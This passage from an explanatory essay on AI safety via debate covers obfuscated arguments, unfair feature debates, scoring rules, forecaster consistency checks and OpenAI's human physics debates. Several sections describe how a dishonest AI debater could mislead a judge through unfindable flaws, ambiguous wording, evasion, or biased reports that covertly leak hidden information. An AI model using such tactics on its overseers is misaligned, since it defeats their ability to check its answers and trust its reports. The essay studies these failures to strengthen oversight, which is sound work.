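| 15 to 16 | 1 | 1 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 15 |

After four halvings, Alice is committed to saying that 15 is prime. The judge divides 15 by 3, and Alice loses. The judge's only other work is four additions, to check that each split adds up to the count before it.

Alice could have split her numbers differently, but at least one half would still have been false. Her total was one too high, so the errors in the two halves had to add up to one and couldn't both be zero. The same happens each time a false half is split, so she eventually has to make a false claim about a single number.

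If Alice had truthfully said six, Bob would have had no false count to pick. Whichever halves he chose, she could have given the true counts and finished with a correct statement about one number. So her best strategy against a perfect opponent is to start with the true total.

Counting primes suits this method because the two halves of the range can be counted independently. The number of primes up to 8 doesn't affect the number from 9 to 16, so Bob can dispute the count for one half and accept the count for the other.

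### The opponent has to know which half is false

Bob won because he knew the true counts. At the first split he had to know that there are two primes from 9 to 16, and he needed similar knowledge at each of the next three. If he had known only that seven was the wrong total, he would have had to guess a half each time, and his chance of arriving at 15 would have been one in sixteen.

A small chance of error at each split matters more in longer debates. If Bob picks the false half 99% of the time, he has a 96% chance of getting through four splits without a mistake, but only a 37% chance of getting through 100. At 90% accuracy, his chances are 66% over four splits and about one in 38,000 over 100.

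A debate with 100 splits would settle the number of primes up to 2¹⁰⁰. The judge would still only need to check 100 additions and test whether one number is prime. Lying would also be easy for Alice. She could make up a total and then, at each split, make up two numbers that add up to the previous one. She could use formulas that estimate the number of primes in a range to keep her numbers plausible.

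Bob would have to count primes himself to check even the first split. Irving and colleagues cite a best known method that takes roughly 2^(*n*/2) steps to count the primes up to 2^*n*. At a billion steps a second, that is 13 days for *n* = 100 (about 10¹⁵ steps) and about 40 trillion years for *n* = 200. An honest Alice would have to do the same computation, because she would need true counts to defend a true total.

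So a flaw in a false claim can take one line to state and a moment to check, but far more work to find than the lie took to tell. Irving and colleagues' theorem still holds because it assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* also describes the original theory as having a polynomial-time judge and computationally unbounded debaters. Later researchers have tried to limit the work an honest debater has to do. In the rough model of debate from the first section, the theorem covers only the case where the opponent always finds the flaw (*f* = 1), the judge always upholds it (*j* = 1) and spurious objections never succeed (*s* = 0).

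Newer theory suggests that the judge's share of the work is even smaller. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits of a debate a judge must inspect to decide it correctly. If a circuit of *s* logic gates can answer the question, the judge needs at most log *s* + 3 bits. For a circuit with a trillion gates, that is 43 bits, using base-2 logarithms. For every problem that debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. This count covers only what the judge reads, so Bob still needs 13 days.

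For some questions, Bob's work takes little computation too. Irving and colleagues mention the average of a large data set, which debaters could settle by claiming averages for smaller and smaller groups until they reach one entry. With a million entries, that takes about 20 halvings. Bob can read all the entries and work out every average he needs in seconds, so he can easily trace a false average to its source. Irving and colleagues add that the debaters would need to describe each group in a way the judge can understand.

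## False claims with no short disproof, or none that can be found

### A factor that nobody can find

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that cryptographers made by multiplying two large primes and published as a challenge. Nobody has recovered the primes. A quick computation called a primality test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal the factors.

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano imagine a debate about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors other than itself. Alice falsely says that it has none. She claims separately that there is no prime factor below some number X and that there is none above it, and she picks X so that both claims look equally likely to be false. Bob has run a primality test, so he knows that at least one of the claims is false, but not which.

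If Bob could always tell when Alice was lying, he could factor the number by halving the range about 2,000 times at most, as in the debate about primes. The judge could then confirm the factor with one division. But Bob would need far more work to find the flaw than Alice needed to tell the lie, because she only had to pick X.

Alice can also make Bob's complaint about his own argument. To defend the true answer, Bob has to prove that the primality test works, by stating a lemma and showing that the test is reliable if the lemma holds. Alice replies that one of these two steps must be wrong, though she can't say which. A judge who checks any one step of Bob's proof will find it correct, and a judge who checks one small piece of Alice's argument, such as the claim that no factor lies in some narrow range, will almost certainly find that correct too. The judge could tell the arguments apart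 by checking enough steps, but Barnes and Christiano point out that anyone who can check that many doesn't need a debate. Both sides could just write out their whole proofs for an automated checker.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice. Bob could explain that proving a primality test correct is far easier than factoring a 617-digit number. Alice should have been able to find any mistake in his proof, but his own failure to find a factor means nothing. Judges could learn to reject arguments like Alice's. Barnes and Christiano worry more about long arguments with hidden errors that look just like honest ones. They ran into such arguments when people debated physics questions.

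The example also depends on how much the debaters can compute. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reported that an Anthropic researcher had used the AI model Claude and idle graphics processors to factor RSA-896, a smaller challenge number. Before then, a claim that RSA-896 has no factors would have been hard to refute, but a single division is now enough. RSA-2048 is still out of reach for ordinary computers. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) likewise reported that keys of 2,048 bits or more were still secure.

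### Ordinary steps to an extraordinary result

Two debaters can settle the result of a long simulation by repeatedly halving it, as long as each step has only one possible outcome. Irving and colleagues noticed that this fails if the steps are random, because a liar can choose the noise.

Suppose a simulated share price rises or falls by £1 each day with equal probability, and the debate is about what it typically does over 100 days. Alice says that it rises by £100. The debaters repeatedly halve the period until they reach a single day, when Alice says the price rose by £1. The judge checks whether this could happen and finds that it could, since the price rises on half of all days. Every other day in Alice's account would pass the same check, but the chance of 100 rises in a row is about one in 10³⁰.

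None of Alice's steps contains a flaw that Bob can point to, because only the whole run is implausible. In this example he can easily show that by pointing out that the price rose on all 100 days, when random rises and falls should mostly cancel out. Irving and colleagues call evidence like this an implausibility witness, and they doubt that one always exists. In a simulation of the weather, for instance, tiny changes in the wind can produce completely different weather a few weeks later. Alice might be able to steer the simulation towards a hurricane by choosing a few individually ordinary gusts, while the average wind and every other simple statistic stayed normal.

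They considered two other replies. The question could specify all the random numbers in advance, so that only one run is possible and halving works again. But the debaters would then have to know what those numbers lead to, and Irving and colleagues thought that practical AI systems probably couldn't learn this, especially for chaotic processes. Alternatively, Bob could present a second run that is just as plausible at each step but ends differently, which is evidence that single runs can't settle the question. However, a dishonest debater could use the same reply against a typical run, so it may let in spurious objections.

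The 2018 paper left the problem open. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a protocol in which both debaters contribute to each random draw, so that neither can choose the noise.

### Many small pieces of evidence

Sometimes no single fact refutes a false answer, because the truth depends on many facts together. Kovařík and Carey study this in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* with a simple model called feature debate, in which debaters can only choose which facts to show.

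The world in this model is an infinite list of features, each a number between 0 and 1. The correct answer to the question is the value of some function *f* of the features, which is also between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no question, 1 means yes and 0 means no. The debaters know every feature. Each gives an answer, and then they take turns revealing one feature at a time until each has revealed *N*. The model assumes that debaters don't lie about features, on the grounds that the opponent could point out such a lie and the judge could check.

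The judge starts with accurate beliefs about how likely different worlds are, updates correctly on the revealed features, and ends with an estimate of *f*. A debater's score is the opponent's distance from this estimate minus its own. A debater therefore benefits from predicting this estimate. Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting if the best strategies always lead to the true value of *f*.

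The debate is truth-promoting if *f* depends on at most *N* features, because either debater can reveal all of them without help, but the error can reach its maximum if *f* depends on *N* + 1 features.

Suppose a lottery ticket wins only if all four of its digits match the draw, and each digit has a one in ten chance of matching. The ticket has won, but each debater can reveal only three of its features. The honest debater reveals three matching digits, and the dishonest one reveals irrelevant facts such as the ticket's colour. The last digit still has a 10% chance of matching as far as the judge knows, so the judge estimates a 0.1 probability that the ticket won. Both debaters can predict this, so their best answer is 0.1 even though the truth is 1. With a fourth round, the honest debater would have revealed the last digit and won. Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair because one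 side has to show much more than the other.

On other questions, the judge can't be sure of the answer until the end. To know whether the number of yes votes in a ballot is odd, the judge has to see every vote, because any hidden one could change the answer. If each vote is equally likely to be yes or no, the judge's confidence in either answer stays at 50% until the last vote appears. If yes votes are rare, the judge feels confident throughout but changes answers each time a debater reveals a yes.

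A dishonest debater can also stall by raising spurious objections that take longer to answer than to make. It raises an unlikely problem, such as a passport that won't arrive in time, and the judge's estimate drops sharply. The honest debater then has to use a turn to reveal an equally unlikely solution. If each solution takes several turns to explain, the dishonest debater can keep raising problems until the debate ends.

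The model gives better results when the pieces of evidence are independent. Each piece then multiplies the judge's odds by a fixed amount, so both debaters reveal their strongest evidence first. Even so, a short debate can favour the wrong side. Suppose the judge starts at even odds, twenty facts each multiply the odds of the true answer by 1.2, and one fact against it divides them by four. After seeing all the evidence, the judge would give the true answer a probability of 91%. But the judge's estimate is 23% after one round and 30% after three, and it doesn't pass 50% until the eighth.

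Irving and colleagues suggested that one debater should summarise all the evidence and the other should challenge any part of the summary. Here, the honest debater could say that the twenty facts together multiply the odds by 38. The opponent would then have to find a group of facts whose strength the summary overstates, much as Bob looked for a false count of primes. This works because the strengths of independent pieces of evidence can simply be multiplied. Irving and colleagues weren't sure that the method would give the right result when evidence combines in more complicated ways.

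Short debates also do well if a few features matter much more than the rest. Kovařík and Carey consider a version in which each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature, and each feature can affect the answer at most half as much as the one before. After *N* rounds, the error is at most *L*/2^⌊√*N*⌋, where *L* limits how much the answer can vary between worlds and the brackets mean rounding down. If *L* is 1, the error is at most about 3% after 25 rounds and 0.1% after 100.

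They also propose testing for failing debates by swapping the order of the speakers. If changing who speaks last moves the judge's final estimate from 0.2 to 0.6, the answer must be wrong by at least 0.2, half the gap, in some worlds like this one. But a failing debate can still pass this test, as the lottery debate does, because its estimate is 0.1 whoever speaks last.

The model probably understates how well debate works on questions like the lottery one. Its judge treats the revealed features as if they were chosen at random, so it infers nothing from what the debaters leave out. A human judge might wonder why the dishonest debater never showed a digit that didn't match. The model's debaters also can't make general claims. In an ordinary debate, the honest debater could say "all four digits match" and win if the opponent couldn't name one that didn't. Kovařík and Carey think that general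 claims, and rules that hold debaters to them, are critical to whether debate works.

### Knowledge without an argument

Some experts know that an answer is wrong but can't explain why to anyone else. Imagine two copies of a model, Alice and Bob, trained on a million labelled photographs of moles. Alice correctly says that a mole is cancerous. Bob says it's harmless and points out that it is small, round and evenly coloured, which the judge can see. Alice can only reply that it looks like the cancerous ones, because her evidence is spread over a million photographs. Her track record doesn't help either, because Bob has the same one.

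Barnes and Christiano distinguish between knowledge gained by reasoning step by step and knowledge gained by finding patterns in data. Debate is designed to check the first kind. Barnes and Christiano think experts can be justified in being 90% confident about many things that they couldn't prove to a layperson in a reasonable time, using only steps the layperson could check. An expert's concepts may make the problem easy, but the expert may trust those concepts because of long experience rather than any argument.

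When no short disproof can be found, a false claim can defeat debate even if the expert sees through it. A physicist may find the opponent's argument suspicious only because problems tend to get messy when people approach them that way. The physicist has half noticed a real error, but the judge has no way to confirm it.

Irving and colleagues expected a milder version of this problem. If a concept follows fixed rules, a judge who doesn't understand it can still check that a debater has followed the rules, as with an inference in unfamiliar mathematics. But people routinely use complex concepts that nobody knows how to reduce to rules. A debater may also need a method of reasoning that the judge doesn't know, such as the mathematics of probability, and would first have to convince the judge that the method is sound.

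In a comment on the update, Barnes accepts that debate probably doesn't work very well for knowledge that comes from patterns, and suggests imitative generalisation instead. In this method, an AI system helps people find a written account of the patterns in the data. People judge whether the account is plausible and then use it to make predictions themselves. For the moles, the judge would rely on a general description of cancerous moles, so Alice would not need to defend each diagnosis. Such a description might still be too long or too strange for people to assess.

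Claims about the future pose a different difficulty because nothing yet exists that could settle them, whereas a biopsy could settle a diagnosis that rests on tacit knowledge.

### True statements that mislead

A debater can also mislead the judge without saying anything false. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could make a set of correct claims that together suggested a wrong conclusion. Their rules required the opponent to choose one claim to dispute, but none of them was false. So they added a question to every round about which answer is better, given everything the debaters said in that round. This turns the misleading suggestion into a claim that the opponent can dispute. Kovařík and Carey warn that a debate about whether someone is arguing fairly may be harder to judge than the original debate.

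The extra question doesn't help if the answer is right but the debater is using the debate to communicate something else. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe but also wants to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage. If several beams have cracked, any one of them is enough to prove the bridge unsafe. The debater can pick the ones that suggest neglect, and the judge will still reach the correct verdict. All four conditions for lying to be harder can hold here, because they only concern whether false answers lose.

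To measure how much a debater could convey in this way, Holland and colleagues use the protocol in which both debaters contribute to the random draws. The debate is about a long random computation that writes one bit, a 0 or a 1, at each step. One debater reports the probability that the next bit will be 1, and the shared draw then decides the bit. The opponent can stop the debate to dispute a report. The judge then estimates the true probability by sampling the step many times, and the debater who made the report loses if it is too far from the estimate.

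The debater also knows a yes-or-no fact unrelated to the verdict. It adds a small amount Δ to every report if the fact is true and subtracts Δ if it is false. This slightly changes how often 1s appear, so a reader of the finished record can work out whether the fact is true.

Holland and colleagues prove that if the bias Δ is less than a quarter of the error that would make the judge reject a report, the debater's chance of winning stays within 1.4 percentage points of what it would be with exact reports. Meanwhile, the information about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T*, where *T* is the number of steps, until it reaches a fixed share of all there is to learn. They assume that every step is at least slightly random, because a debater has little room to bias a report about a step whose result is nearly certain.

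Because Δ is squared, a debater who halves the bias needs four times as many steps to convey the same amount. Even for the least sensitive computations the result covers, Δ must be below 1/2,400, so Δ²*T* takes more than 5.7 million steps to reach 1. A computer can easily run that many steps, but no person could read a debate that long. The proof is also about leaking a fact the debater knows, not about making the judge believe something false. For debates in ordinary language, where a debater can choose examples and wording far more freely, Holland and colleagues offer the bridge as an illustration but no measurements.

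Holland and colleagues also propose a defence that lets the opponent dispute the average of the last *W* reports as too high or too low, as well as disputing single reports. An unbiased debater with a true answer still wins at least 60% of the time, while a debater whose bias is large enough for the check to detect wins less than 1%. The smallest bias that the check is sure to catch shrinks with the square root of *W*, so catching a bias half as large requires checking four times as many steps, all of which the judge has to sample. They claim only that this defence limits the strategy they studied. A debater could avoid detection by alternating between reports that are too high and too low in a pattern that depends on the hidden fact, because the errors would average out to zero.

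## Forecasts, counterfactuals and other claims that nothing yet settles

Some claims have no test that could settle them the way a biopsy could settle a disputed diagnosis. The simplest example, mentioned by Irving and colleagues, is a coin flip that the judge never sees. Suppose the coin landed heads and both debaters saw it. Alice says heads, Bob says tails, and nothing they add makes either answer more believable. Alice knows that Bob is lying but can't point to a flaw in his claim. In the rough model from the first section, the chance of finding a flaw is zero, so telling the truth gives her no advantage.

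The debaters could end that dispute by uncovering the coin, but a forecast is like a claim about a coin that nobody has tossed yet. A debater can still be wrong about the odds. If Alice says that an ordinary coin has a 90% chance of landing heads, Bob can refute her before the toss by showing how often such coins have landed heads. Refuting a forecast therefore means showing that its probability doesn't fit the evidence available now. A single toss that landed tails wouldn't refute Alice, because things with a 10% chance happen one time in ten.

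Many forecasts also rest on claims about the present, which the judge can check. If Alice expects a satellite to launch in March because its rocket has passed every test, Bob can produce a report of a failed test. But a debater can defend a bad forecast using only true facts, especially when the answer depends on many small pieces of evidence.

### Admitting ignorance

Irving and colleagues proposed that judges reward a debater for admitting ignorance, provided the debater can defend the admission. In the holiday debate, Alice could say that Alaska and Bali are too different to rank. To beat her, Bob would have to name an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets.

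A small game illustrates this. It ends in a number, which Alice wants to be high and Bob wants to be low. The debate is about whether best play leads to 4 or less, and it can cover only two moves. Alice moves first. If she goes left, Bob chooses 2 over 7. If she goes right, Bob can end the game at 4 or give her a third move, a choice between 5 and 1. He ends it at 4. Two moves are therefore enough to show that the answer is yes, so Alice can't defend a claim not to know it.

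If the 4 is replaced with a 10 and Alice goes right, Bob must either accept the 10 or give her a third move, which the debate doesn't allow. He can't show that the result is 4 or less, so Alice has justified her claim that two moves can't settle the question. With a third move, she would take the 5, and the answer would be no.

More moves would resolve the uncertainty in this game, but no amount of debate will reveal the result of next year's election. Debaters may be tempted to plead ignorance on such questions, since nobody knows the future for certain. Irving and colleagues warn that debate is useless if the best strategy is always to argue that nobody can know anything. Developers would notice if debaters did this on every question, but they might miss the opposite failure, in which a debater who should admit ignorance answers confidently and wins because the opponent can't prove that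 the question is open.

Answering "I don't know" also throws away information. A weather forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain doesn't know whether it will rain, but the forecast is still useful. Debaters therefore need a way to state probabilities and a reason to state them honestly.

### Why picking a winner rewards exaggeration

Barnes and Christiano found that naming a winner gives debaters the wrong incentive. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge picks whoever gave the actual outcome a higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time, so a model trained to win would learn to exaggerate.

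Their solution is to replace the verdict with a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters expect their best score when they state the probability they actually believe. One example is the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Scores are zero or negative, and higher is better.

| Debater | Score if the claim is true (98% chance) | Score if it is false (2% chance) | Expected score |
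|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, says 98% | −0.020 | −3.912 | −0.098 |
| Dishonest, says 99.99% | −0.0001 | −9.210 | −0.184 |

The dishonest debater outscores the honest debater by 0.02 when the claim is true and trails by 5.3 when it is false. On average, the honest debater leads by 0.086. If each debater receives its own score minus its opponent's, the game is still zero-sum, but training maximises the expected score instead of the chance of winning.

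The same holds for any probability. If the true probability is *p*, a debater who states *q* expects a score of *p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*). The slope of this expression, *p*/*q* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so overstating and understating the probability both lower the expected score.

The size of the penalty depends on the scoring rule. The Brier score, the usual measure in forecasting research, is a proper rule that takes the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better. In this example the honest debater expects 0.0196 and the dishonest one 0.0200, so the penalty for claiming near-certainty is very small. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a related weakness, using a hypothetical set of 50 questions with even odds and 50 about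 events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but only guesses on the other questions averages 0.125. One who learns nothing about the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the even-odds questions gets a better average, about 0.10.

All of these scores require somebody to find out what happened, usually for more than one claim. The dishonest debater stays ahead until one of the 98% claims turns out false. If the claims are independent, the honest debater needs 35 of them for a better-than-even chance of taking the lead, and 114 for a 90% chance.

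Developers would have to wait until 2040 to score any claim about 2040. They could use the judge's verdict in place of the outcome, but debaters would then do best by stating the chance that the judge says yes. Kovařík and Carey's lottery debate had this problem, since both debaters did best by predicting the judge's mistaken estimate of 0.1. Developers could also train debaters on questions that have already resolved and hope that they stay honest on unresolved ones, but honesty is harder to carry over to new kinds of question. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of questions about pandemics before 2020, which had few useful precedents.

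### Forecasts that contradict each other

A debater can expose inconsistent forecasts before the outcome is known. Suppose Alice gives an event a 40% chance of happening by the end of 2028 and a 30% chance of happening by the end of 2030. Anything that happens by the end of 2028 has also happened by the end of 2030, so at least one of her numbers is wrong. Bob can point this out in a sentence, and the judge can confirm it without knowing anything about the subject.

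Bob could also make money from Alice's inconsistent forecasts. He sells her a ticket for 40p that pays £1 if the event happens by 2028, and buys one from her for 30p that pays £1 if it happens by 2030. Both prices are fair by her own probabilities, and Bob is 10p ahead. If the event happens by 2028, the two payouts cancel, and if it hasn't happened by the end of 2030, neither ticket pays, so he keeps the 10p either way. If it happens in 2029 or 2030, he collects £1 on top of the 10p. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book, and they call probabilities coherent if nobody can make a Dutch book against them.

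AI forecasters have often failed such tests. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, asked GPT-4 for quantities that can't fall over time, such as how many people will have climbed Mount Everest by 2025, 2028 and later years. It gave strongly inconsistent answers to 16% of these questions. On a harder test, which compared the chance of A given B with the chance of B given A, it was strongly inconsistent 59% of the time. Prompting the model to consider each question alongside its opposite reduced strong contradictions between the two from 10.9% to 2.9%, but contradictions between different wordings of a question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

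Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues ran ten kinds of consistency check. They counted a failure when the contradiction was at least about as bad as giving the two main American parties a combined 110% chance of winning the presidency. On questions from forecasting websites, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed 58% of the checks that compared an event with its opposite. In 27% of another set of checks, it made the same mistake as Alice did about 2028 and 2030, giving an event a clearly higher probability than something the event implied.

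Newer models make fewer of these mistakes, at least when they can see their own answers. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores for most models on checks such as whether they rate bitcoin at least as likely to pass $200,000 as $220,000. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked three models for related forecasts, first in separate chats and then in a single one. In separate chats, the researchers could make a Dutch book more than half the time for almost every combination of model and rule. In a single chat, they could do so in only 10% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and one in 30 for Gemma 4.

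An opponent would find more contradictions by questioning separate copies of a debater than by reading one transcript. But copies of an honest debater would contradict each other too, so a contradiction is only weak evidence about which side is lying.

An honest debater can also look incoherent because of how it has to answer. Suppose it knows that claims A and B can't both be true but doesn't know which is false. If it gives each a 50% chance and the judge treats them as independent, the debater seems to accept a 25% chance that both are true. Barnes and Christiano's rules let a debater's answer depend on earlier answers, so it can give A a 50% chance and then say that B has no chance if A is true.

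A liar can avoid contradictions. If the evidence supports a 10% chance that an event happens by 2028 and a 20% chance that it happens by 2030, a debater who says 70% and 80% is badly wrong but consistent. Answering 50% to every question also passes several of the consistency checks that Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues used.

They did find that more coherent forecasters tended to be more accurate. Across the models they tested, failures on a check of conditional probabilities correlated with Brier scores at 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. For the check on opposites, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. However, when they adjusted one model's forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts improved on the targeted checks but not reliably on other checks or in accuracy. They suggest having an adversary choose the checks a forecaster is most likely to fail, which is much like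 the opponent's job in a debate. Such an adversary could catch a careless liar, but not one whose false claims are all consistent with each other.

### What would have happened otherwise

Forecasts usually resolve if people wait, but counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if something had been different, never do. If a town builds a bypass and Alice says that traffic would have doubled without it, people can observe only the traffic with the bypass in place.

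Barnes and colleagues ran into a different problem with a physics question about slinkies. Videos showed definitively how a slinky behaves, but their debaters couldn't find a convincing explanation. Anyone who doubts the answer can drop another slinky, but nobody can rerun a town's last ten years without its bypass. Bob could point to similar towns that built no bypass and saw little extra traffic, but Alice could reply that those towns differed in some other way. This is Duhem's problem again, because the comparison shows an error in her account only if the towns are alike in every other respect that matters.

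Before a decision, the same claims are conditional forecasts, such as the chance that traffic falls if the town builds the bypass. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues let such questions resolve to "None" if the condition is never met. A scoring rule can then score only the forecasts about the option people chose, and a liar can exploit this. Suppose two plans each have an 80% chance of success, and Alice says the second has a 1% chance. If the judge believes her and chooses the first, nobody scores her forecast about the second.

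The town could restore the penalty by occasionally choosing a plan at random. If it picks the rejected plan one time in 20 and multiplies the resulting score by 20, Alice's expected score is the same as if her forecast always counted. But the town would then sometimes have to carry out a plan that everyone expects to fail, and it would be unlikely to accept that if the plan were dangerous.

Some forecasts also change the outcome. If depositors believe a forecast that their bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, but if they believe a forecast that it is safe, it survives. A scoring rule would reward either forecast, provided people believed it. Fluri and colleagues use the term "fixed point" for a prediction that remains accurate after people have heard it, and they note that a question can have several. Two debaters could then argue for opposite answers, and whichever forecast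 people believed would prove right.

### Experiments with groups of AI forecasters

Recent forecasting experiments have tested whether models forecast better after reading each other's arguments. Most have no judge and nobody who defends a false forecast, so they measure how much criticism helps rather than whether a debater who lies tends to lose.

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, used 202 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus forecasting tournament. Three models forecast each question independently, then read all three forecasts and the reasons for them, and forecast again. The researchers took the median as the group's forecast and measured log loss, the negative of the logarithmic score, so lower is better.

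In groups made up of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, log loss improved from 0.501 to 0.481 when all three had the same background information (p = 0.017). A standard correction for running four tests would raise that p-value to about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Log loss improved by a similar amount when each model had different information, but that result was not statistically significant. Groups of three copies of one model got slightly worse, though not significantly. That lack of improvement matters more for debate, which normally uses two copies of one model.

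Copies of a model may gain little from debate because they agree too quickly. In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave three copies of GPT-5.4-mini up to 20 documents per question and two rounds of discussion. In standard debate, every copy read every document. After one round, their disagreement had fallen by about three quarters and their errors were almost perfectly correlated. In Li and colleagues' alternative, the copies shared half the documents and divided up the rest. They exchanged arguments and the documents they cited, but not probabilities.

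The table gives Brier scores on 250 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and 231 from the forecasting benchmark FutureX. These scores predate a final statistical adjustment that improved the results further.

| Method | Polymarket | FutureX |
|---|---|---|
| Same probability for every question, equal to the actual share of "yes" outcomes | 0.1782 | 0.2290 |
| Standard debate | 0.1815 | 0.2433 |
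| Same documents for all, arguments exchanged without probabilities | 0.1649 | 0.2426 |
| Documents divided, arguments exchanged without probabilities | 0.1647 | 0.2212 |

Standard debate did worse than giving every question the same probability, equal to the overall share of "yes" outcomes, although a real forecaster wouldn't know that share in advance. Li and colleagues credit most of their improvement to dividing the documents. The FutureX results support this, but on the Polymarket questions, hiding the probabilities alone improved the forecasts almost as much. In both cases, the models did better when something stopped them from adopting each other's views.

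Dividing the documents among the copies sometimes allowed one to refute the others. On one Polymarket question, copies that had read everything all relied on the same misleading document, and their Brier score was 0.46. With the documents divided, one copy reached a different view and persuaded the others with an argument that cited its evidence, which lowered the score to 0.07.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) tests deliberate deception, but on questions with known answers about common misconceptions instead of forecasts. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, either debated or traded in a market that used a logarithmic scoring rule. With nine honest copies and one adversary, debate reached the right answer 74.0% of the time and the market 67.6%. With one honest copy and nine adversaries, debate fell to 44.0% and the market to 59.6%. Neither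 split matches a debate between one honest and one dishonest side, and a market on a real forecast could pay its traders only after the event.

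## Human debates on physics questions and errors nobody could locate

In 2019, Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI staged debates in which people played an honest debater, a dishonest debater and a judge who didn't know the answer. They compared getting honest answers from an AI system that knows more than its judges to hiring a physicist to answer a layperson's questions. If the layperson pays more for answers that look good, the physicist can get away with lazy or wrong ones. The team reasoned that if no rules could get honest answers out of a human expert, rules would probably also fail with such an AI system.

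### Physics puzzles for judges who didn't know physics

Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful reasoning but little mathematics. In one, a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts, and the reader has to work out what happens to the water level. It stays the same, because the floating ice already displaces its own weight in water. The team wanted questions that the debaters understood well but that smart, attentive judges often got wrong. They avoided questions that a single decisive argument could settle.

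At first, the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, read the transcripts and picked a winner. The team planned to compare the workers' accuracy with that of people who had read nothing, or only one explanation that might be right or wrong. But the workers tended to rush, so the team switched to motivated judges. These judges could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but the debates still didn't work reliably.

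Barnes and colleagues then aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on a debate, a target that would make elaborate statistics unnecessary. Whenever a liar won, the team tried to work out why and changed the rules to stop it happening again.

By August 2020 they were looking for outsiders to try to beat the rules. Barnes advertised for people who were good at physics and deception and believed that a dishonest strategy ought to win. They would be paid $30 an hour to debate trained honest debaters. Judges now had five minutes to decide the final round. To qualify, they had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong, which selected for people who could follow an argument but didn't already know the answer.

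### Evading the question

In free-text debates, a dishonest debater could often win by not answering questions. In one debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand, asked what "varying" density meant, and added a new question. Judges lost track of which questions still needed an answer.

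Reading more carefully would not have solved this. As Barnes told Filan, a layperson who hears two physicists accuse each other of a mistake can't tell which accusation to look into. The debaters do know, so the team wrote rules that let them steer the debate towards the mistake:

1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time, made up of two to four claims and at most 250 characters long.
2. Each debater then lists objections to the other's argument.
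3. The debater facing an objection either concedes it or challenges it. Challenging it means being willing to let the whole debate depend on it.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round.
5. When no challenged objections are left, or the debate reaches its limit on rounds, the judge decides who won the last round. That debater wins the debate.

These rules made it harder to change the subject, but someone still had to choose which objection to pursue. If the two debaters took control at random, a liar could return to the same pointless question whenever they had control and keep the debate going forever. Barnes and Christiano therefore deducted a small part of a debater's score each time that debater chose. An honest debater who knows where the flaw is can recover several deductions by winning, while a liar who attacks a sound argument keeps losing points without finding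 a flaw.

### Words with two meanings

Short claims are easier to judge but also more ambiguous. In another iceberg debate, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, "the iceberg" sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. Each step was true in one sense of "the iceberg", but no single sense made both true. If the opponent denied that the displacement increased, the liar could say that "the iceberg" meant only the ice, which does displace more once it sinks. If the opponent denied that the water would spill, the liar could say that it meant the ice and the air bubble together.

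The honest debater could try to explain this to the judge in 250 characters, but that didn't work reliably. The team's solution was cross-examination. Whenever an AI debater made a statement, the system would save a copy of the debater, and the opponent could later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy wouldn't know which half of the argument the opponent was attacking, so it couldn't choose the convenient meaning.

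Suppose the opponent asks whether the iceberg's displacement includes the air bubble. If the copy says no, the opponent can accept that the displacement increases and attack the claim that the water spills over. If the copy says yes, the opponent can attack the claim that the displacement increases. If repeated questions get different answers, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction. This questioning happens outside the main debate, and the judge reads only the exchanges that a debater quotes.

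Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the human debaters used substitutes. One was to return to the point where a term first appeared if a debater's explanation of it surprised the opponent, who could then make different choices from there. This relied on good faith, because a losing debater could have kept sending the debate back. Another was to have a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement answer instead. This gave debaters a reason to leave clear notes about what they meant.

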